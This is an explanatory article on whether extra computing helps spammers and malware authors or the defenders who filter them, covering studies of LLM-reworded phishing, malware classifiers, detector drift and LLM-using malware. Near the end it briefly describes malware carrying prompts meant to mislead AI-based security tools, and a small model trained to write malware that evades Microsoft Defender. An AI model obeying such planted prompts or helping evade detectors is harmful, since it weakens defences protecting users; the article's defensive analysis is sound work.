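Spammers seem to use AI mainly to polish their writing. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but they did not sound more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which suggests that the senders were testing which wording got past filters or attracted more clicks.

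The collection consists of emails that Barracuda had already caught, so the study shows that filters catch a great deal of AI-written spam, but it can't show how much gets through. If AI helps spam evade filters, AI-written emails could make up more than 51% of the spam that reaches inboxes. Shein (2025) reports in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that one of the researchers, Asaf Cidon of Columbia, is not worried as long as the spam remains text-based.

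Other estimates are higher. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of phishing written by language models, cites an industry report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of phishing emails. "Signs of AI use" may be a looser standard than the Barracuda study's, and the figure comes from KnowBe4, a company that sells anti-phishing training.

#### Computing that persuades the reader

Spammers can also use computing to make each email more convincing. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested this on 7,700 people in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. A program searched the web for information about each person and had a language model write an email based on it. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing.

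*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) found that 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated emails, the same share as for emails by human experts. It estimates that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Spammers with higher profits can afford to have more emails blocked, so a filter that catches the same share of phishing as before may face many more attempts.

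### Spam that a language model has reworded

Rewording an email is a much simpler attack than searching for words that fool a filter. The spammer doesn't need to run the filter to reword an email, so a larger filter doesn't increase the computing required.

In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Afane, Wei and colleagues tested three widely used filters on 600 phishing emails and 600 legitimate ones. They then had GPT-4o reword the phishing emails to look less suspicious, first with instructions alone and then with three examples as well.

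| Filter | Original phishing missed | Reworded, instructions only | Reworded, with examples | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 1.8% | 6.8% | 19.5% | 4.5% |
| Proofpoint | 1.3% | 7.7% | 15.8% | About 7% |
| SpamAssassin | 4.0% | 9.2% | 22.5% | 4.3% |

Gmail missed more than ten times as many phishing emails after the most effective rewording. The false-positive rates are also far above 1%, which is surprising for products people rely on every day. The researchers sent all the emails themselves, so the filters probably lacked much of the sender information they normally use, and the error rates may not apply to ordinary mail.

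When the researchers used large language models as filters, these also missed more phishing emails after rewording. In a second test with 400 phishing emails, most of them financial scams, GPT-4 missed one of the originals and 35 of those reworded with examples. Gemini missed 14 originals and 89 reworded emails. Proofpoint missed only 24 of the same reworded emails, but it wrongly flagged 32 of 400 legitimate emails, compared with six for GPT-4. In a separate test in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, a later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 97.25% accurate on 381 emails, with no false positives.

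Retraining helped even simple filters. Afane and colleagues trained three traditional classifiers on a collection that included reworded phishing emails. The classifiers' accuracy on reworded emails rose by 10% to 13%, and the best reached 94.4%. None is a large neural network, so the improvement came from the training data. The gain may not last if spammers switch to a new style, because the training and test emails were reworded in similar ways.

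#### Does it matter which model writes the phishing?

The choice of generator can greatly affect detection, but the effect varies by detector. Chen and colleagues tested five academic and five industrial phishing detectors without retraining them. Nine of the ten did worse on phishing emails written by language models than on those written by people. The two kinds of email came from different collections, so authorship may not explain the whole difference.

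In a more controlled test, the researchers gave six generators the same prompts. The table shows three detectors' scores on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 1 is perfect detection and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Generator | SecureNet | T5-Phishing | PhishingV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Gemini | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Claude | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
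| DeepSeek | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Llama | 0.64 | −0.13 | 0.47 |
| Ministral | 0.64 | −0.15 | 0.49 |

Ministral is a family of small models, while the first three generators are leading commercial ones. SecureNet did much better on Ministral than on the others, as a defender hoping to catch small generators would want. But T5-Phishing did worse than guessing on Ministral, and PhishingV3 did about equally well on all four. How easy a small generator is to catch evidently depends on the detector.

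Detection rates alone can be misleading. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of DeepSeek's phishing, while XGBoost, a detector based on decision trees, caught 87.8%. Yet both had an MCC of about 0.20, probably because XGBoost also flagged many legitimate emails.

The method of rewording also affects how well a filter detects phishing. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the same 1,600 phishing messages, SecureNet's MCC was 0.74 after a program mainly replaced words with synonyms, and 0.46 after a language model rewrote the messages more freely. The freely rewritten messages that SecureNet missed were less likely to contain obvious signs of phishing, such as urgent language or requests to log in, even though their purpose hadn't changed.

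### What filters know besides the text

Rewording a spam email doesn't change the information about its sender. A mail filter can still check whether the server has permission to send mail for the address it uses, and whether earlier mail from that sender was spam. It can also examine links and attachments, detect a sudden flood of similar messages, and learn from the emails people report.

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, give an idea of how useful this information is. They ran SpamAssassin, a free filter, on two versions of about 2,000 old spam emails. One version kept nearly all the original headers, the technical lines that record details such as an email's route. The other kept only basic ones such as the date and subject. In both versions, they replaced the real addresses and updated the date.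 They then took the emails SpamAssassin had caught and altered the text in two ways, by swapping suspicious words for milder ones and by having GPT-3.5 reword it.

| Headers | Spam caught at first | Caught spam that passed after word swaps | Caught spam that passed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete | 62% | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| Basic only | 9% | 0% | 73.7% |

With nearly complete headers, the filter still caught more than 90% of the spam that GPT-3.5 had reworded. With only basic headers, it missed most of the reworded spam, but it had also missed 91% of the original spam. The emails were about 20 years old and the filter used its default settings, so a well-maintained filter might do better on the text alone.

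The rewording cost about 0.17 cents per email. GPT-3.5 refused to reword about a fifth of the emails, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%. A more capable generator is therefore not always more useful to a spammer, although a spammer who runs an open model can choose one that refuses less.

Research on text alone may underestimate deployed filters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark lacks signals available to real mail systems. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) addresses part of this gap with 23,100 AI-generated variants of real emails. The variants include details of links and attachments, which earlier collections lacked.

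Gmail combines many such signals. Android Central's *Gmail now uses a new AI model to try and fend off* quotes Google's description of a model that checks "hundreds of threat signals" when another part of the system flags a risky message. The sender's conduct also affects whether genuine mail is delivered, and Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters*, sets out steps legitimate senders can take.

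Spammers can also weaken some of these signals. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that attackers use AI to make each file or message slightly different, so a list of known threats is less likely to match the next one. In 2025, 18% of the malicious emails identified were conversational. These often had no link or attachment, just a request to reply or carry out a routine task, which left the filter little to check besides the text and the sender. If such an email comes from a hacked account with a good reputation, the sender's history may count in its favour.

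## Has more computing given defenders an advantage over malware?

More computing alone has not given defenders a clear advantage. In several comparisons, decision trees small enough to train on a laptop have matched or beaten much larger neural networks, and general-purpose language models have done worse than trees trained on malware. Fresh samples have usually helped defenders more than bigger classifiers have.

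### How malware classifiers work

Many malware classifiers, like the one released with EMBER2024, use a list of numbers that describe a file, including which Windows functions it uses and how random its bytes look. The classifier runs these numbers through a series of decision trees, each of which applies a few yes-or-no tests and raises or lowers a running score. During training, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, a method called gradient boosting.

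Other classifiers need no hand-picked features. MalConv, a convolutional network, reads a file's raw bytes and learns which patterns go with malware. A language model can instead read the output of a decompiler, which translates machine instructions into code closer to what a programmer would write.

Defenders can also run a suspicious program in an isolated test environment and record what it does, which can reveal behaviour hidden in the file. But Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRIAGE-CPG* that this takes a lot of resources, and that some malware detects the test environment or stalls until the test is over.

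The generator here can be a person, a toolkit or a language model that writes code. A tool that only alters existing files so that they no longer match known samples may need almost no computing. Malware datasets usually label files by family or behaviour, not by the kind of generator that made them, so the comparisons below test whether bigger detectors catch more malware in general.

### Small trees against larger networks

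Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, compared trees with MalConv on 200,000 Windows files, half of them malicious.

| Classifier | Parameters | Training time | Malware caught at 0.1% false positives | At 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | Under 10,000 | 3 hours | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| MalConv | About 1 million | 10 days on two graphics processors | 92.2% | 97.3% |

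MalConv had at least 100 times as many parameters as the decision trees and caught slightly less malware. But the trees needed another 20 hours of feature extraction on a laptop, and they relied on people knowing which features to extract. Both classifiers would probably do worse in practice, because more than 40 antivirus products had already flagged each malicious file in the collection.

In *SOREL-20M*, Harang and Rudd (2020) compared a neural network with decision trees on nearly 20 million files, and the network did better. Both used the same features, but the network was also trained to predict how each piece of malware behaves. Harang and Rudd had already found that this extra task improves detection, and the software for the trees didn't support it, so the network's advantage may not come from its size. They also report that performance keeps improving with more data, and that commercial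 classifiers train on tens to hundreds of millions of samples.

Networks that read raw bytes have improved since 2018. *Malformer* (2026) reports that a MalConv successor able to read very long files in full raised accuracy on a harder version of EMBER from 91.3% to 93.3%. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) built a raw-byte transformer with an accuracy of 98.35%, higher than both of their baselines. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of benign files it cleared) was 98.32%, which implies it caught about 98.6% of the malware. However, it wrongly flagged 1.94% of benign files, nearly twice the 1% limit.

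High accuracy can also depend on what the benign files have in common. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained MalConv on a collection of about 184,000 Windows files. On software built with familiar developer tools, it caught 99.92% of the malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Canale then excluded all the benign programs built with one set of Microsoft tools from the training data. MalConv scored 18% of these programs above 0.999, where 1 means certainly malicious. Keeping false positives at 1% or less would have required a threshold so high that MalConv caught no malware.

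MalConv's AUC in this test was still 0.958, so AUC alone would not have revealed the failure. Decision trees using features of file structure caught 99.2% of the malware. A version of MalConv that read whole files did no better than the original. The network had apparently learned to recognize familiar developer tools, a shortcut that worked only while the benign files came from those tools.

### General-purpose language models

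Having billions of parameters doesn't by itself make a language model a good malware detector. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on decompiled code from 2017. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 80.1% accurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.2%, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, 48.1%. A tree-based classifier reached 98.5%. Unlike these language models, it had been trained on labelled malware, so this is another case where familiarity with malware mattered more than size. On files from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 71 of 120 malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 of 28 benign ones.

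Newer models still miss a lot of malware. Sava and colleagues tested eight of them on 600 Windows programs, half of them malicious. Each model could label a program benign, suspicious or malicious. The best overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled 65% of the malware malicious and another 12% suspicious, and wrongly labeled 4% of the benign programs malicious. Gemma 4 26B labeled 88% of the malware malicious but classified only 37% of the benign programs correctly.

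The number of parameters didn't explain these differences. Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 26B and Gemma 4 31B are similar in size, but the Qwen model was among those that flagged fewer programs, while both Gemma models flagged many.

Reading more code didn't reliably help either. The programs contained about 1,000 functions (separate blocks of code) on average, and a fixed formula chose up to 75 for the model to read first. The model could then read up to 30 more. Gemini 3.1 Pro read about 5 of these extra functions per program, while the model with the worst overall score read 14. In a separate test with a cheaper Gemini model, raising the first limit from 75 to 100 functions caught two more of the 100 malicious programs but wrongly flagged two more benign ones. Extra reading mostly cleared up false alarms. If the first functions contained nothing suspicious, the model had no evidence to help it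 choose which others to read.

Cost also limits how defenders can use large models. *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (2026) tested only smaller or cheaper models because routinely running the largest ones on many files would be "economically unattractive". *Semantic Preprocessing for LLM-based Malware Analysis* (2025) argues that detection doesn't need transformers. For the harder task of sorting malware into types, it used a BERT model with 110 million parameters instead of DeepSeek models with 1.5 billion, which were slow to train and gave less satisfying results.

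Microsoft's Project Ire uses more computing on each file. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*, it is an agent that analyzes a program with decompilers and other tools before classifying it. Microsoft tried it on about 4,000 difficult files that automated systems had not classified, which takes less computing than running a large model on every file.

### How quickly detectors go out of date

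Malware changes, so a classifier trained once gradually loses accuracy, a problem researchers call drift. Many early studies hid it by randomly splitting old and new files between training and test sets. The classifier could then train on one variant of a malware family and be tested on a close relative. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that such flaws had inflated published F1 scores, some as high as 0.99.

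In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended this work to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They compared Drebin, a simple linear classifier, with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. With apps from all years mixed together, the classifiers' F1 scores were 0.85 and 0.84. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, their monthly F1 scores averaged only 0.50 and 0.49. On average, they caught about 40% of each month's malware and wrongly flagged roughly 2% and 3% of benign apps.

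Retraining recovered most of the loss. For the results in the table, experts labeled a share of the new apps each month, and the classifier trained on them.

| New apps labelled each month | Total over four years | Drebin, average F1 | DeepDrebin, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Replacing the linear classifier with the neural network never changed the score by more than 0.03. Labelling the 1% of new apps that the classifier was least sure about, about 40 a month, raised the score by 0.13 for Drebin and 0.16 for DeepDrebin. Choosing uncertain apps makes each label more useful. Labelling every new app would mean about 138 a day, more than the 80 that Kan and colleagues cite as an average company's limit. Labelling a quarter would mean about 34 a day and achieve nearly the same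 result as labelling them all.

Later work confirms the problem. *LAMDA* (2025) tested four types of Android detector, including decision trees and a neural network. All did well on apps from the training period, but much worse as the time between the training and test apps grew.

Windows malware seems to drift more slowly. Canale trained trees on three months of files from BODMAS, a dated collection of Windows programs, and tested them on the following 11 months. The AUC never fell below 0.9986. But a threshold meant to give 0.1% false positives gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62%, about six times the target, in another. Malware from new families grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The trees caught 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families. With monthly retraining, the overall detection rate stayed between 96% and 99.5%.

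#### New malware and evasive malware

Malware that has already escaped other detectors is harder to catch than malware that is merely new. Joyce and colleagues mixed 2,709 files from new families with 303,000 benign files, and did the same with a "challenge" set of malware that antivirus products had at first missed. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the operator lowers the threshold to catch more malware. The decision trees scored 0.90 on the new families but only 0.57 on the challenge files. Random guessing would score about 0.01 on the new families and 0.02 on the challenge files.

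Even these tests leave out the most evasive malware. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file as benign if no antivirus product flagged it at least 30 days after it first appeared, so a malicious file that every product still missed counted as benign. Most other malware collections also rely on antivirus verdicts, so reported detection rates give little evidence of how well detectors catch malware that nobody has found.

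### Tests of deliberate evasion

An attacker who changes a malicious file has to keep it working, which makes evasion harder than rewording an email. When Canale tried published methods of altering files, those that needed no knowledge of MalConv's inner workings fooled it at most 1% of the time. A method that used this knowledge fooled it on 2.6% to 16.8% of files, depending on how much data the method could add. Howe and colleagues found that attackers gain when both sides double their computing, but they studied text, and the finding may not hold for malware.

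Real attackers can also learn from a detector's verdicts alone. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no product flags them.

Microsoft's 2020 evasion contest invited researchers to defend and attack malware classifiers. The winning defence, described in *Against All Odds* (2020), relied on diversification. This fits Galat and Rizoiu's finding that differently trained text detectors miss different texts.

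#### A small model against Microsoft Defender

In 2025, the security-testing company Outflank presented a 7-billion-parameter language model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write evasive malware. After three months of training, the model's malware got past Microsoft Defender about 8% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*. Outflank argues that large AI laboratories train their models for broad skills such as mathematics and restrict this kind of use, which leaves room for small teams to build specialized models.

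The main limitation is that Defender stopped about 92% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about nine attempts for an even chance of getting one through. Each failure could also alert the defender and provide a sample for the next update. But an attacker who can first test files on a private copy of the product would face less of this risk.

The result shows that a fairly small generator can sometimes evade a major commercial product. It is unclear whether the generator beat a larger model, because Defender combines several kinds of protection and the 8% figure doesn't show which ones failed.

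### Malware that uses language models

Attackers have begun to use language models in real attacks, mainly to work faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in late 2025 attackers used AI increasingly often and became more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Faster production gives defenders more new files to analyse, though it doesn't make each file harder to detect.

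Some malware calls a language model while running. In November 2025, Google described two such families, PromptFlux and PromptSteal, in a report that called the technique "still nascent", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google*. PromptSteal uses a model to generate short Windows commands that collect information from the victim's computer. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* explains that defenders who search for specific pieces of code may miss these commands because they are new each time. Google saw APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, use PromptSteal in Ukraine. PromptFlux was less of a threat, since it could not break into systems by itself, and Google disabled the resources behind it.

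PromptSteal uses a model with 32 billion parameters, according to Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection*. The model runs on an outside service, so neither the attacker nor the victim needs a powerful computer. Defenders therefore can't assume that an attacker with little hardware has only a small generator. However, the malware has to contact the service, so defenders can watch for that contact and the service may be able to block it.

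Help Net Security also describes FruitShell, which contains prompts meant to mislead security systems based on language models. A small program can therefore include text that might mislead a very large detector but would have no effect on decision trees.

### Why no virus detector can be perfect

Fred Cohen, a computer scientist, showed in the 1980s that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

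1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists. It always finishes, and its answer is always right.
2. Someone writes a program that contains a copy of the detector and runs it on the program's own code.
3. If the detector answers "virus", the program does nothing. If the detector answers "harmless", the program spreads.

Either answer is wrong, so the perfect detector can't exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. More computing doesn't help, because the argument applies to any detector, however large or fast.

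The theorem rules out only a detector that is right about every program. A detector could still catch nearly all the malware that people actually write. It could also answer "unsure" or accept some false positives. One that blocks every unfamiliar program would stop every new virus, but it would also block a lot of useful software. Anderson and Roth mention the theorem but still consider classifying files without running them an important layer of protection, because it can stop malware before it does any damage.

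The proof also doesn't show a small program defeating a large detector, because the program in step 2 contains the whole detector and so is at least as large. It must run the detector to the end before it spreads, so a defender who could watch it for long enough would see it spread. In practice, defenders can't watch every program indefinitely.

### What defenders rely on besides classification

Security companies collect malware from their customers' computers and exchange samples under sharing agreements. VirusTotal, a Google service, runs each submitted file through dozens of antivirus products. A file that gets past one company can therefore become a training example for the others, which gives defenders an advantage that a lone attacker can't easily match.

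Rapid updates limit how long malware can evade detection. When VirusTotal rescanned the challenge files at least 30 days after they first appeared, five or more unrelated products flagged each one. Some of these updates add signatures, which match known malicious files and need very little computing. The files could still have done harm before the updates arrived.

Watching what a program does helps when its file reveals little. In the test by Sava and colleagues, 31% of the files had a wrapper, such as a packer or installer, which can hide the real contents. Wrappers were about as common among benign files as malicious ones, so a wrapper alone isn't evidence of malware. Encrypted contents look random without the key, like the output of a pseudorandom generator, so a larger classifier gains nothing by reading them. But the program has to unpack itself before it can run, and defenders can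 then observe its behaviour.

Canale tested this kind of monitoring in a simulation of a large company's network. Simple signatures found 73% of the attacks, but with 4,640 false alarms a day. A system that combined weak signals about linked people, devices and programs found 71% with at most ten false alarms a day. The links helped most with attacks that left traces in several parts of the network, raising the share found from 62% to 81%. The simulation had unusually complete records, so a real company would probably do worse. The system's overall detection rate was 30% on new types of attack that Canale added after tuning the rules, compared with 97% on the earlier types.

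Computing cost less than $0.0003 per million recorded events in this simulation, but the attention of the people who investigate alerts was scarce. When the simulated company grew tenfold, the share of attacks that one monitoring system could find with at most ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%. Using a language model to screen the alerts removed about 90% of the false ones, but also discarded every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks the system had detected.
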